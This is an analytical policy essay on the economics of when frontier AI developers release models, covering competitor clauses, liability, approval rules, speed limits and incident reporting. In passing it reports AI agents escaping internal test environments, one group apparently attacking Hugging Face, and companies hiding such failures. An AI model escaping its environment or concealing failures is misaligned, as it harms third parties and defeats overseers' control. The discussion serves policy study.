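| OpenAI, April 2025 | Release a highly capable system without comparable safeguards | Reduce its own safeguards, on several conditions |
| Google DeepMind, 2025 | Fail to adopt similar protections | Decide not to adopt some of its own |
| Anthropic, February 2026 | Release comparably risky models first | Release a model that it classifies as dangerous |
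| Meta, February 2025 | Offer the same dangerous ability (implied, not stated) | Treat its own model as less risky |

OpenAI's clause is the most detailed. Before it relaxes anything, the company has to confirm that the rival's release happened, acknowledge the change publicly and judge that the change won't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It also has to keep its safeguards stronger than the rival's. Google DeepMind's framework is vaguer. It recommends some protections for the whole industry, but says that whether the company adopts them may depend on whether others do.

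Meta's definition of risk can work in the same way, although its framework has no explicit clause about competitors. A model reaches Meta's top risk level only if it would "uniquely" enable a catastrophe. If a rival already sells a model with the same ability, Meta's model arguably no longer meets that condition.

Anthropic's clause has changed the most. Its older policy let the company lower its safeguards if another developer passed a danger threshold without equivalent protections, but required it to then acknowledge the risk and press the US government to act. Firstpost reported that the February 2026 version dropped the commitment to pause when a model outgrew the company's safety measures. TBPN Digest (2026) summarizes the new rule as letting Anthropic release models it considers dangerous if competitors have released comparably risky ones first. The Next Web adds that the company now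 commits only to matching its competitors' safety efforts.

The companies have two main reasons for such clauses. One is that a lone pause might achieve nothing or do harm, since the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace. Kaplan told TIME that it made no sense to make "unilateral commitments if competitors are blazing ahead", according to The Next Web. Anthropic also cited "heightened competition" and the lack of effective regulation. The other reason is marginal risk, the extra danger that one more model adds. If criminals can already get a dangerous tool from one company, a second company protects few people by withholding its own.

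The argument from marginal risk is much stronger for misuse than for accidents. An attacker needs only one unguarded model, so a second adds little risk unless the first company later withdraws or fixes its own. But each company's agents can escape independently, so every unguarded model adds to the risk of an accident. Suppose an unguarded model has a 5 percent chance of causing a serious accident in a year. If their accidents are unrelated, five such models have a 23 percent chance of causing at least one. The incidents behind most of the 2026 pauses were accidents of this kind, so a rival's carelessness would have been a poor reason for a company to relax its own safeguards.

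These clauses also reduce the blame a company can expect for being second to drop a safeguard. Suppose five developers each spend $30 million on safeguards, and the first to abandon them can expect blame that costs it $40 million. No developer wants to go first, because it would lose $10 million overall. Once one has, a company with a competitor clause can point to the rival and to its own published policy. If blame is then expected to cost it only $5 million, it gains $25 million by following. A company without a clause would be publicly breaking a promise, and if that costs it $35 million, it keeps its safeguards.

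Suppose each developer has a 10 percent chance of abandoning its safeguards regardless, perhaps because it is too poor to pay for the harm or has misjudged the risk. Without the clauses, an average of 0.5 of the five companies ends up with no safeguards. With the clauses, the average is about two, because there is a 41 percent chance that at least one company abandons its safeguards, and then all the others do too. The industry looks equally careful in both cases until the first company drops its safeguards.

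OpenAI's conditions would make the collapse less complete, because OpenAI has to stay more protective than the rival it is responding to. But the least careful company would still determine how far the others could relax their safeguards, and that company could be outside the US. Amodei writes that US developers are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. If a clause counts releases from any country, and a developer abroad launches without comparable safeguards, the restraint may last less than a year.

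However, a framework's wording doesn't determine what a company will do, because the company may have good reasons not to do everything the framework allows. Anthropic gave up its commitment to pause in February 2026 but paused training that summer and again in November. OpenAI had a clause that might have allowed it to relax, but it ended its September pause by announcing tighter security.

Conversely, Anthropic says in its revised policy that it will delay development if its leaders believe both that it is leading the race and that the risk of catastrophe is significant. This puts the burden on the developer whose delay would do most to slow the frontier. But developers can't see most of what their rivals are doing internally, and Amodei says the American ones are rarely more than a few months apart. If they all made the same promise, each could honestly believe that another was ahead,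 and none of them would have to slow down.

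## When is waiting worse for society than going first?

Firms choose when to launch based on their own gains and losses, so a wait that suits them can be too long or too short for everyone else. In the standoff with a gap of $60 million, two firms that each lost $5 million a month waited six months on average. Suppose customers would gain $20 million a month from the product, beyond what they pay for it. The wait then costs customers $120 million and the firms $60 million, or $180 million in total. Suppose also that the product has a 15 percent chance of doing $2 billion of harm to people who could never get compensation, and that six months of extra testing would halve that chance. The testing would reduce the expected harm by $150 million, which is less than the cost of waiting, so the delay does slightly more harm than good.

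If customers would gain only $10 million a month, the delay would cost $120 million in total and would be worthwhile. The firms would wait six months either way, because neither the customers' gain nor the outsiders' harm affects what the firms earn. *Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles, 2023) similarly concludes that an unregulated market is unlikely to limit AI's risks in the way that would be best for society. Even the term "insufficient entry", which means that too few firms launch early, describes only a loss to the firms.

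A delay can allow time for better tests and for building defenses, but only if somebody uses the time for that. Meanwhile, people go without the product, and any fault that shows up only in real use stays undiscovered.

### The case for adopting slowly

Acemoglu and Lensman (2024), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, ask how fast an economy should adopt a technology that might be disastrous. Each sector uses either an old technology or a new one that improves faster. If a disaster happens, some of the sectors that switched can't switch back. Acemoglu and Lensman give the example of schools, which may be unable to get rid of chatbots even after it becomes clear that they harm learning.

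A sector should switch once its yearly gain is larger than

(chance of a disaster this year) × (chance of being unable to switch back) × (long-run loss from being stuck).

The first term shrinks with every year without a disaster. The least dangerous sectors should therefore switch first, and the others should follow as society grows more confident.

In a numerical example, the new technology has a 20 percent chance of being disastrous, in which case the disaster takes 20 years on average to arrive. Half of the sectors using the technology would then be stuck with it and suffer damage worth one to five times their output. After 20 years without a disaster, the 20 percent chance falls to about 8 percent, and after 40 years to about 3 percent. Suppose the old technology improves by 2 percent a year. Full adoption of the new one should then take about 40 years if it improves by 2.6 percent a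 year, and almost 60 years if it improves by 3.8 percent.

When the technology improves faster, only the dangerous sectors should wait longer to adopt it. The possible damage grows with the technology's abilities, and a short delay gives up little compared with the large future gain. Where the possible damage is smaller than what a sector produces, faster improvement is a reason to adopt sooner. The formula implies that the safest sectors should start after about 9 years instead of 18.

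The decades in this example are not a forecast for AI. They depend on the assumption that the new technology starts out no better than the old one, so society gives up very little at first by waiting. If it started out 50 percent better, then with slower growth, about 12 percent of sectors would switch at once under the formula, and all of them would by about year 29.

Firms switch too early in this model because they bear only part of the damage. In Acemoglu and Lensman's example, firms bear the square root of the damage, so a firm whose sector would suffer damage of four times its output counts only two times its output. In the slower case, firms would finish switching roughly a dozen years too soon. They may also switch in the wrong order. AI-generated disinformation could be terrible for democracy but profitable for social media companies, so those companies might be among the first to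 switch.

A first-mover penalty slows each firm in proportion to what it fears losing itself, rather than the harm it could do to others, so the wrong firms can still go first. Acemoglu and Lensman suggest keeping the most dangerous sectors closed to the technology until it looks fairly safe, since a uniform tax on its use would slow everyone without changing who goes first.

### Harms that only show up in use

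Acemoglu and Lensman assume that society learns about the danger as time passes, whether or not anyone uses the technology. Gans (2025), in *How learning about harms impacts the optimal rate of artificial intelligence adoption*, calls this "lab learning" and shows that the case for delay depends heavily on it, because people learn nothing by waiting if they can learn about a harm only by using the product.

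Gans uses a model with two periods. Suppose a product would bring $10 billion a year in benefits if everyone had it and, if harmful, would also do $50 billion a year in damage. When only use reveals the harm, the chance of discovering it in the first year equals the share of people who have the product. The table shows what share of people should get the product in the first year, assuming that both years count equally and that, where testing works, a year of testing is certain to find the harm.

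| Chance that the product is harmful | Only use reveals harm, and the firm can withdraw the product | Only use reveals harm, and it can't | Testing reveals harm, and the firm can withdraw the product | Testing reveals harm, and it can't |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 percent | 100 percent | 71 percent | 100 percent | 0 |
| 22 percent | 100 percent | 44 percent | 0 | 0 |
| 30 percent | 100 percent | 0 | 0 | 0 |

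In the last row, a full release loses $5 billion on average in the first year. But there is a 70 percent chance that the product turns out to be safe and brings in $10 billion the next year, and that chance is worth $7 billion today. So the release is worth $2 billion overall and should go ahead, even though everyone expects a loss in the first year. If a year of testing could show whether the product is safe without a release, waiting would be worth the full $7 billion.

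When the firm can't withdraw the product, releasing it to only some people can be the best choice. A cautious society that would otherwise not have released it at all should release it to a few people, and an optimistic one that would have released it to everyone should withhold it from some.

Which column applies depends on the harm. *Learning about potential harms from artificial intelligence*, published in *Economic Policy*, lists misinformation, disruption to education and the replacement of workers as harms that are hard to assess without a real market. Gans argues that laboratory tests work well when a product behaves the same way outside the laboratory, and badly when people change their behavior in response to it. Frontier AI has some harms that show up in testing and others that emerge only through use. Anthropic discovered its Mythos model's hacking ability before releasing it,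 but the first lawsuit over a teenager's death came 25 months after Character.AI opened its service.

Character.AI also shows that a company can withdraw a product but not undo the harm it caused. Whether a company can withdraw a product depends on how it was released. A developer can switch off a chatbot that runs on its own computers, but Meta couldn't recall LLaMA once someone had leaked it. The argument for going early is therefore strongest for products that a company can switch off and whose likely harms are mild and quick to appear. A waiting game over such a product is especially wasteful, because each firm is waiting for information that nobody will have until one of them launches.

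Both sides are open to limited experiments. Acemoglu and Lensman acknowledge that it may be worth adopting a technology in a few sectors as an experiment. Gans (2024), in *The Right Way to Regulate AI*, recommends small-scale experiments instead of a pause in AI development.

Small experiments will often miss rare harms, though. Suppose a chatbot seriously harms someone once in every 100,000 months of use. A three-month trial with 10,000 people would have only a 26 percent chance of including a case. A hundred million users would produce about a thousand cases in the first month.

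### Waiting for nearly perfect cars

The best-known estimate of the harm such caution can do concerns driverless cars. *Why Waiting for Perfect Autonomous Vehicles May Cost Lives* (2017), from the policy research institute RAND, describes how RAND researchers Nidhi Kalra and David Groves compared two futures for the United States.

| | Early release | Late release |
|---|---|---|
| First sold to consumers | 2020 | 2040 |
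| Safety at first, compared with the average human driver | 10 percent safer | Nearly perfect |
| Time to reach 80 percent of all miles driven | 40 years | 30 years |
| Lives saved by 2070 | 1.1 million | 580,000 |

Waiting leads to about 520,000 more deaths in this comparison. In their full report, *The Enemy of Good*, Kalra and Groves also tried 500 other sets of assumptions and found none in which waiting for large safety gains saved lives in the long run. At best, the number of deaths was about the same.

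The estimate of extra lives saved is so large because early release gives self-driving cars more time to spread and improve. Very few of those lives are saved by the first cars' slight safety advantage over people. About 37,000 people died on American roads in 2016, and cars that were 10 percent safer would have prevented about 370 of those deaths if they had driven a tenth of all miles. Kalra and Groves assume that the cars improve mainly by driving, and are nearly perfect by 2035 if they go on sale in 2020. Waiting saves about as many lives only if the cars can improve quickly without widespread use, which *The Enemy of Good* calls implausible.

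Waymo's experience is some evidence against that judgment. After only 7 million driverless miles, and without selling a car to a consumer, it was reporting far fewer injury crashes than human drivers. But these are the company's own figures, they cover injuries in a few cities rather than deaths nationwide, and the work took well over a decade. The figures suggest that a company can learn a lot from a small fleet, but they don't show that it can do so quickly.

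Kalra and Groves (2017), in *RAND Model of Automated Vehicle Safety (MAVS)*, stress that their model calculates deaths from users' assumptions about how fast automated vehicles will spread and improve, and doesn't predict those rates itself. The model leaves out hacking, according to Transport Topics' *Self-Driving Cars Could Save Lives Even Before They're Perfected, Report Says*. RAND disclosed that Kalra's spouse was president of Nuro, a start-up developing self-driving vehicles, and said this had no influence on the research.

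A regulator would also have trouble applying a rule that lets cars onto the road once they are 10 percent safer than people. Kalra told Transport Topics that nobody yet knew how to show that a car had reached the required level of safety. According to a study quoted in Schneier on Security's *AI vs. Human Drivers*, cars could sometimes have to be driven hundreds of billions of miles to prove they are reliable.

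Public reaction could reverse the result. Kalra warned that a backlash against one crash, even by a fairly safe car, could halt the industry and lead to the most deaths of all. Kalra thought the right time to launch was probably when the cars were somewhere between slightly better than the average driver and nearly perfect. The first company to launch could save lives by launching early, but a bad launch could lead to more deaths by holding back the whole industry.

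### Progress that nobody outside can see

RAND's comparison assumes that a car kept off the road does no harm. The equivalent assumption is less reliable for AI, because a developer that postpones a launch can keep improving its models and using them internally. Some of the 2026 delays covered training, but delaying only the release may do little to reduce the danger.

In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Drew Fudenberg and Andrew Koh study when two firms would slow their development without a government forcing them to. Each firm chooses how fast to develop, from zero up to a maximum speed. Its profits rise with its own capability and fall as its rival becomes more capable. Safety research advances at a constant rate, *g*, that is slower than the maximum speed. Once the more advanced firm gets ahead of safety research, both firms risk a disaster that would permanently end their profits.

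The risk depends on how far the leader is ahead of safety research, so a pause doesn't remove it right away. If the lead is three months of full-speed work and safety research moves at half that speed, the leader has to pause for six months before the risk is gone.

The firms can race at full speed, or they can pace, advancing together no faster than safety research. To see which can last, let α be the rate at which a firm's profits grow with its own capability and β the rate at which they shrink with its rival's. Racing is faster than pacing by 1 − *g*, so if both firms race, each firm's profits grow faster by (1 − *g*)(α − β) than if both pace. If one firm slows down while the other keeps racing, the slower firm gives up (1 − *g*)α in profit growth.

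The outcome depends on how the risk of disaster in a race compares with these two amounts. In one of the paper's examples, α is 2, β is 1 and safety research moves at half speed, which makes the amounts 0.5 and 1. When the risk is below 0.5, lasting restraint is impossible, because either firm would do better by racing. When it is above 1, an all-out race can't last, because a firm would gain by slowing down for a while even if its rival didn't. Between 0.5 and 1, the firms may either race or pace, depending on what each expects the other to do. Faster safety research lowers both amounts and so makes pacing easier to sustain.

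Fudenberg and Koh then suppose that each firm's progress stays hidden until the firm deploys the result, which happens after a fixed lag. A firm that is supposed to be pacing can sprint in secret. By the time its rival finds out, the firm has a lead equal to the lag times 1 − *g*. With a lag of six months and safety research at half speed, the lead is three months of full-speed work. The rival can then start racing, but it can't undo the lead.

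In the middle range of risk, pacing therefore lasts only if the lag before a rival discovers a secret sprint is short enough. Suppose the risk is constant whenever the leader is ahead of safety research, and the firms discount future profits at a rate of 3, as in the example. The longest lag that allows pacing is then about 0.6 units of time when the risk is 0.9, but only 0.2 when the risk is 0.7. Secret sprinting is more tempting when racing is less dangerous, so the rival has to be able to discover it sooner.

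Judging by the model, waiting to release models could encourage firms to race to develop them. The model's lag is fixed and the same for both firms, but real developers lengthen the lag whenever they hold back a finished model. If they all held back for fear of failing first, each would know less about the others' progress, and any understanding to slow down would be harder to maintain. Fudenberg and Koh suggest letting outside evaluators, such as the research organization METR, track progress inside the companies. Rivals could then see each other's progress without anyone having to release a model early.

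Hidden progress may be more dangerous than the model implies. In the version with a lag, only deployed systems earn money or cause disasters, but OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face after escaping from an internal test. Developers also benefit from hidden models if they use them to speed up their own research. On the other hand, Fudenberg and Koh leave out penalties that fall only on the leader. In their model, a disaster ends both firms' profits, so neither firm gains by having the other take the risk.

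### Letting defenders go first

A developer can also give defenders a model before attackers can get it. In *The Oracle's Gambit*, Christoph Landolt and colleagues work out how many weeks this early access should last. The laboratory's payoff is

defenders' welfare − (cost of delay per week × number of weeks withheld from attackers).

Defenders' welfare is the damage they suffer plus the cost of their own work, counted as a negative number. In a public release, the number of weeks is zero. In an embargo, neither side gets the new model during the 48 weeks the analysis covers.

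Defenders need a head start because they have more to do. An attacker has to find a flaw and write a program that exploits it, while a defender has to find the flaw, write a patch, test it, ship it, and then wait about nine weeks for everyone to install it. The paper estimates the chance of completing each step in a week with different AI models. Its estimates for Anthropic's Mythos Preview and the older Claude Opus 4.6 imply the following average times. These exclude attackers who work backward from a finished patch.

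| | Defender ships the patch | Attacker is ready |
|---|---|---|
| Public release (both have Mythos) | 10.2 weeks | 7.1 weeks |
| Early access (only the defender has Mythos) | 10.2 weeks | 11.7 weeks |
| Embargo (both have Opus 4.6) | 13.2 weeks | 11.7 weeks |

Only early access puts the average defender ahead. When attackers and defenders have the same model, improving it from GPT-4o to Mythos raises attack frequency from 0.27 to 0.34 on the paper's scale and hardly changes defenders' welfare.

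For Mythos, the laboratory's best choice is 24 weeks of early access. Compared with a public release, this lowers the frequency of attacks from 0.34 to 0.27 and raises defenders' welfare by 3.48, where 1 is the damage from exploiting a completely unpatched flaw for a week. Each week of delay reduces the laboratory's payoff by 0.05, or 1.2 in total, leaving a net gain of about 2.3. Landolt and colleagues repeated the analysis with capabilities drawn at random from the range of their estimates. Early access was the best choice in 80 to 95 percent of cases, depending on which model was replacing which.

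The 24-week figure is less certain than the general result. The best window is only 12 weeks if there is one flaw to fix instead of two. Landolt and colleagues had no public data on the cost of delay, so they tried a range of values and picked one. They also had a language model play five security experts and estimate the AI models' abilities from test results, rather than measuring them directly. But there is some direct evidence that early access works. Before the public could use Mythos, Mozilla used it to find and fix 271 flaws in its Firefox browser, about ten times as many as it had found with Opus 4.6.

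The analysis includes only one laboratory, a serious omission when firms are watching each other. If a rival sells a comparable model to everyone after six weeks, the remaining 18 weeks of a 24-week delay protect hardly anyone. Competition also makes the delay more expensive. Frontier models lose revenue share on OpenRouter so quickly that a typical version would lose three quarters of its share in 24 weeks.

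The laboratory in the model also cares about defenders' losses as much as its own. A laboratory that cared only about the cost of delay would release to everyone on the first day. Landolt and colleagues acknowledge that a laboratory's preferred window may be shorter than is best for society. The window could also be too long, because the laboratory's cost of delay doesn't include what ordinary customers lose by waiting.

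Early access protects people against misuse more than against accidents. It gives defenders time to fix their software before attackers get access to the model, but an agent that ignores instructions will ignore the defenders' instructions too. Early access would still help in that case, because a few hundred partners would run into the problem before millions of customers did.

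## Could rules make going first costlier on purpose?

A government that thinks developers are releasing AI models too early could try to turn their race into a waiting game by adding a penalty of its own. It could use liability, an approval process, mandatory accident reporting, or policies that make early release less profitable. Some of these measures mainly affect the first firm to release, while others affect every firm. Penalizing only the first firm can leave the race in place.

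### How large the penalty has to be

Choi and colleagues don't include a penalty in their model, but one is easy to add to their formulas, and the figures below include it. In the first of the two earlier cases, the two products share a 58 percent risk of being unsafe, and an early entrant keeps 90 percent of the market. Both firms launch early and expect $13.0 million each, although each would expect $15.5 million if both tested first.

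Suppose the government fines any firm that launches alone in the first period and turns out to have an unsafe product. Without the fine, launching alone is worth $21.8 million. The firm has a 58 percent chance of having to pay, so a fine above about $11 million makes launching alone worth less than waiting together. Each firm then waits if it expects its rival to wait. But the fine doesn't apply when both launch, so a firm that expects its rival to launch still prefers to launch too, which is worth $13.0 million, compared with $4.2 million for waiting. Even with a fine of $1 billion, both firms might still launch in the first period.

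A fine on every firm that fails in the first wave removes the loophole. If each failing firm pays the whole fine, a fine above about $15 million makes waiting the better choice for a firm whatever its rival does. If two firms that fail together split the fine, as they split liability in the model, it has to exceed about $30 million.

Ordinary liability can have the same effect. If a firm had to pay a little over $130 million for an unsafe product instead of $100 million, both firms would wait, even if the rule also covered firms that launched later. Because the products are alike, a follower avoids the liability by watching the leader.

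The same fine does damage when tests are poor. In the second case, both firms were right to launch early and expected $5.5 million each. A $16 million fine on every early failure would stop both from launching early and reduce what each expects to $2.4 million. A regulator can't tell the two cases apart without knowing how good the firms' tests are.

These profits leave out harm to everyone else. Choi and colleagues find that neither firm should launch early if a failure would hurt society badly enough and the two periods count about equally. So too high a fine is mostly a problem for products whose failures would do little harm.

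### Which firm liability falls on

The legal test matters as much as the amount. Under negligence law, a court asks whether a firm took reasonable care against harms it could have foreseen. The first firm whose AI agent fails in some new way can argue that nobody could have foreseen it, but that argument won't work for a second firm that makes the same mistake after the first accident was in the news. Negligence law can therefore be harder on the follower than on the leader.

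Under strict liability, a firm that goes first must pay for the harm it causes even if it was careful. The European Union's revised product liability rules, which apply to products sold from 9 December 2026, come close to this. They cover software, and a victim has to show that the product was defective but not that its maker was careless. However, unless a member state has opted out, a maker can avoid liability by proving that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge of the time, a defence that is most useful to the firm that goes first.

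Choi and colleagues also work out how much a firm should pay. Let *D* be the harm to society from an unsafe product and *C* the benefit to consumers from a safe one, both measured as multiples of the firm's profit from a safe product. The right liability is

*L* = *D* / (1 + *C*).

If customers gain $3 for every $1 of profit, the firm should pay for a quarter of the harm, because it collects only a quarter of the benefit. If it had to pay for all of the harm, it would hold back some products that were worth releasing. The formula makes a monopolist's timing match society's interest, and it does the same for two firms that decide together. It doesn't stop two rivals from racing, which Choi and colleagues treat as a problem that needs separate measures. It also requires someone to estimate *D* in advance, and nobody can do that with much confidence for frontier AI.

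Some harms would be too large for any company to pay for. In 2024, Gabriel Weil, an American law professor, proposed letting courts award punitive damages for smaller accidents that could easily have been catastrophes, even if the company hadn't acted maliciously or recklessly. Suppose an AI agent has a 1 percent chance of causing an accident that a court could compensate, and a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing $1 trillion of harm through the same fault. The larger harm has an expected cost of $100 million, but no court could collect $1 trillion. To make the company take that expected cost into account, a court would have to award $10 billion in punitive damages for the smaller accident.

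These damages would fall mainly on the first firm to have such an accident, since its rivals could then look for the same fault in their own systems. But a court would have to estimate the probability of a disaster that didn't happen, and an estimate ten times too high would make the award ten times too high. Many developers also couldn't pay $10 billion.

Weil therefore also proposes compulsory insurance, the most direct remedy for firms too poor to pay. The firm in the earlier example with only $20 million rushed to launch because it had so little to lose. Fairly priced insurance against its possible $200 million liability would cost $30 million, the same as the risk costs a wealthy firm. It would have to raise this money before launching instead of leaving its victims unpaid afterwards.

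Insurance would probably also penalize the first mover. An insurer has no record of claims for a new kind of system, so it would charge the first firm more, then charge followers less if nothing went wrong. It might also refuse to cover the worst cases, or misjudge them as badly as the developer does.

American nuclear insurance shows another way to arrange liability. The owners of each reactor site buy about $500 million of private cover. If an accident costs more than that, the owners of all the country's reactors contribute, up to roughly $160 million per reactor. This gives each owner a reason to care how its competitors run their plants. A similar fund for AI would protect victims better, but it would also make followers pay for the leader's accident, so firms would have less reason to wait for someone else to go first.

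### Approval before release

The first firm to apply for approval often has more work to do than later applicants, even when the same rule applies to all of them, as Stern found for medical devices. A regulator can decide how uneven to make this burden. It could put most of it on the leader by requiring a full review of the first model with some dangerous ability and letting later models show only that they are comparable, much as the FDA does for many medium-risk devices. Publishing its tests in advance and giving them to every model would spread the burden more evenly.

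Requiring approval has two advantages over a fine. It works on a firm that can't pay, and it works when two firms try to launch together, because the regulator can refuse both.

No general American law requires approval for a frontier model, but three proposals in Congress would let the government block one. The table is based on *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026).

| Proposal | Who would test models | Power over release |
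|---|---|---|
| SAFE AI Act (discussion draft) | Government evaluators inside the companies | The Commerce Secretary could block a model that seemed unacceptably dangerous |
| MONITOR Act | Independent organizations | Every advanced model would need approval |
| FRONTIER Act (revised) | Independent organizations | The government could block dangerous models, but the bill sets no binding federal safety standards |

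The SAFE AI Act goes furthest. Its evaluators would test models before internal use as well as before release, so a developer couldn't avoid the tests by postponing a launch. The draft would also make developers liable for unintended actions their models take against third parties. The attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's escaped agents looks like the kind of accident this liability rule would cover.

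The draft's main weakness is its timetable. The Commerce Secretary could order emergency halts almost immediately, but most of the other measures wouldn't start for 18 months. A typical frontier version loses half its revenue share on OpenRouter in less than three months.

Unlike earlier bills, the three current proposals also leave stronger state laws in place, so a developer could face both a federal review and a state penalty. A September Senate draft would have created a duty of care for AI firms and let Washington block unsafe models, but it would also have overridden state AI laws (Stan, 2026, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*). An earlier draft, the Great American AI Act, would have banned state laws aimed at model development for three years (Future of Privacy Forum, *Frontier AI Goes Federal*). Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, called that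 act the best federal framework so far but thought the ban made it harmful overall. The original FRONTIER Act, introduced in July, also aimed to replace a patchwork of state rules (Ripon Advance, 2026, *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI*).

The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) reviews a plan to have the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department, apply an approval rule. It concludes that the rule would be effective only if CAISI had enough staff and tools to keep up with every frontier release. With roughly five frontier laboratories to cover, government testers might be faster and more independent than a new industry of private ones.

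If the agency fell behind, firms would have to queue for approval, and they might hold back to avoid being the agency's first case. Clear guidance would reduce that problem, as it did for medical devices, but it would also remove part of the penalty for going first.

Approval can even cancel the penalty from liability. In 2008 the US Supreme Court decided that FDA approval of a high-risk medical device blocks many lawsuits under state law. If approval of an AI model gave its developer similar protection, the first firm would accept a delay now in exchange for a smaller loss if the model failed. The Institute for Security and Technology argues that holding developers liable for severe harms, with no blanket protection of this kind, would give their other obligations consequences. But it notes that the plan it reviewed states this only as a principle, without explaining how it would work.

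### Caps and speed limits

An approval rule needs a regulator who can judge each product, but the developer usually knows more. The economists Andrew Koh and Sivakorn Sanguanmoo studied what a regulator should do when it can't see what a developer is learning, or even how fast.

Koh and Sanguanmoo (2024), in *Robust Technology Regulation*, model a single firm that irreversibly expands a technology while privately learning whether it is harmful. The firm wants to expand further than society would like. They look for the rule with the best worst-case result across everything the firm might be learning. That rule is a fixed tax for taking part plus a hard quota on how far the firm can go.

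The tax doesn't rise as the firm expands, so it never affects the decision to stop early. If bad news makes the firm stop, society would want it to stop too. Once the firm reaches the quota, it has to stop however optimistic it is. Koh and Sanguanmoo compare this to a regulatory sandbox, where firms can test new products under lighter rules within set limits.

A tax on each unit of expansion can fail badly, as a simplified example shows. Suppose a firm earns $1 per user if its product is safe and loses $1 per user if it is harmful. The firm believes the product has a 61 percent chance of being safe, so it expects to earn 22 cents per user. If the product is harmful, other people also suffer losses that grow with the square of the number of users, from $100 million at 100 million users to $10 billion at a billion.

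A tax of 20 cents per user leaves the firm with 2 cents per user, so it expands to a billion users if it can. Its expected earnings are then $220 million before tax, while the expected loss to other people is $3.9 billion. The tax raises the confidence the firm needs before it expands, but doesn't limit how far it then goes. A quota of about 28 million users would produce the largest combined gain.

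The worst case for a rule like the tax is a firm that stays just confident enough to continue. Each month without a disaster makes it a little more optimistic, so it continues until one happens. Koh and Sanguanmoo think this pattern is natural for technologies whose harms are rare and extreme. Fines after a disaster help, but Koh and Sanguanmoo find that limited liability keeps them from fully solving the problem.

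Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles also find that an ordinary tax on harm is not enough, because a regulator can't observe what developers believe about the risk. They propose a policy with one stage for experiments and another for public release, as Choi and colleagues describe it.

A fixed quota would eventually hold back a technology that had proved safe. *Technology Speed Limits* (Koh and Sanguanmoo, 2026) therefore lets the limit change over time. In its model, the firm can learn both by expanding and by waiting, and the best rule is a cap on how much it can expand in each period. The regulator sets the cap at the pace it would choose if it ran the technology itself with its current information, and raises or lowers later caps as it learns more.

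A firm can always go slower than the limit. When it does, it has usually seen a reason for caution. Society gains from that caution too, because it stands to lose more from a harmful technology than the firm does. Koh and Sanguanmoo prove that no other rule has a better worst case. They also prove that, if the number of possible technology levels is finite, this is the only such rule that a regulator would have no reason to abandon later. A regulator that threatens a severe tax, for example, may want to drop it once the firm has expanded.

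Neither paper includes a rival, so neither has a leader or a follower. A limit that applied equally to every firm would not directly make any of them want to go second. It could still weaken the incentive to race by reducing the advantage of going first. A firm that can serve only 28 million people before the next review can't take 90 percent of a large market before its rival arrives.

The SAFE AI Act contains something like a speed limit. Hashim and colleagues report that it would let CAISI require companies to specify and respect limits on how fast capabilities grow, or on the inputs to developing frontier models. Computing power is one such input and is fairly easy to measure, but a company that found a better training method could move faster without using more of it. Koh and Sanguanmoo leave open where a limit should be, who should set it and how to enforce it, which are the hardest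 parts for AI.

### Reporting failures and hiding them

The frontier AI laws that American states have passed rely on disclosure. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) says the laws in California, New York and Illinois cover transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. The table's details on the New York and Illinois laws come from The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026) and Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026).

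| Law | Start | Main duties of large developers |
|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | January 2026 | Publish a safety framework, report critical incidents within 15 days, protect whistleblowers |
| New York, RAISE Act | January 2027 | Publish a safety framework, report critical incidents within 72 hours |
| Illinois, SB 315 | January 2027 | Similar duties, plus annual independent audits from 2028 |
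| EU AI Act, rules for general-purpose models | August 2025 | For the most capable models, assess and reduce serious risks and report serious incidents |

Under the EU AI Act's original schedule, the European Commission could start fining makers of general-purpose models in August 2026, by up to 3 percent of their worldwide revenue. Choi and colleagues noted in May 2026 that the Commission had proposed delaying other parts of the Act until 2027.

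These laws apply to every large developer, whether it leads or follows, and the American ones don't fine a company for the accident itself. New York can fine a company up to $1 million for a first violation, such as failing to report. The law covers companies with revenue above $500 million, so the fine is less than 0.2 percent of annual revenue. In the worked example, the fine had to be 15 percent of what a safe product earned in a period. The state fines are therefore much too small to create a waiting game. The EU's maximum fine is large enough to affect a launch decision, if the Commission is willing to use it.

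Published safety frameworks may constrain developers less than they appear to, because some let a developer relax its safeguards when competitors do. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* still describes a consensus forming around publishing and following such frameworks. In *Trust but Verify*, Ziosi (2026) argues that how California implements its law will affect AI governance well beyond the state.

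Incident reports could also encourage firms to wait, because followers could learn from them what went wrong. But under SB 53, companies report to a state office, which will publish only anonymous summaries once a year. Rivals would learn too little, too late, to help them decide on a release. Anonymity also shields the first firm that fails from some of the blame. Faster technical reports to the other developers would make going second more valuable, even if the public never learned whose model had failed.

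Penalties also give companies a reason to hide their failures, as Cruise did after its robotaxi dragged a pedestrian. Suppose a company that reports a failure pays a $16 million fine, and one that hides it has a 25 percent chance of being caught. The fine for hiding must exceed $64 million, or the company does better by staying silent. If regulators find only one hidden failure in ten, that fine must exceed $160 million. Raising the fine for reported failures without raising the fine for hiding them would make hiding more attractive.

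Some regulators reduce or waive penalties for people who come forward. American pilots who report an unintentional mistake within ten days can usually avoid punishment by the aviation regulator, but the protection doesn't cover accidents or crimes. This suits near misses, because they harm nobody and outsiders would otherwise never hear about them. Full protection for serious accidents would remove the penalty for going first. A better rule would fine a company that reports a serious accident just enough to discourage an early launch, and fine a company that hides one several times as much.

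Even that depends on somebody finding the hidden failures. Outsiders will notice when a chatbot harms a customer, but they may never learn that an agent left its test environment and came back. Whistleblower protection helps, and on-site inspectors would too. Schiff (2026), in *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands*, calls independent monitors inside AI companies one of the most promising suggestions. Hashim and colleagues report that a White House task force has told frontier developers to hire external safety auditors by 31 December. Auditors whom a company chooses and pays have a reason to be lenient, so government evaluators like those in the SAFE AI Act would probably be a stronger check.

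### Making it less valuable to be first

A government could also reduce the reward for launching early. In the worked example, a smaller first-mover advantage lowers the fine needed to stop the race. The table again assumes that each failing firm pays the full fine.

| Market share that an early entrant keeps | Fine that makes waiting together possible | Fine that makes waiting best whatever the rival does |
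|---|---|---|
| 90 percent | $11 million | $15 million |
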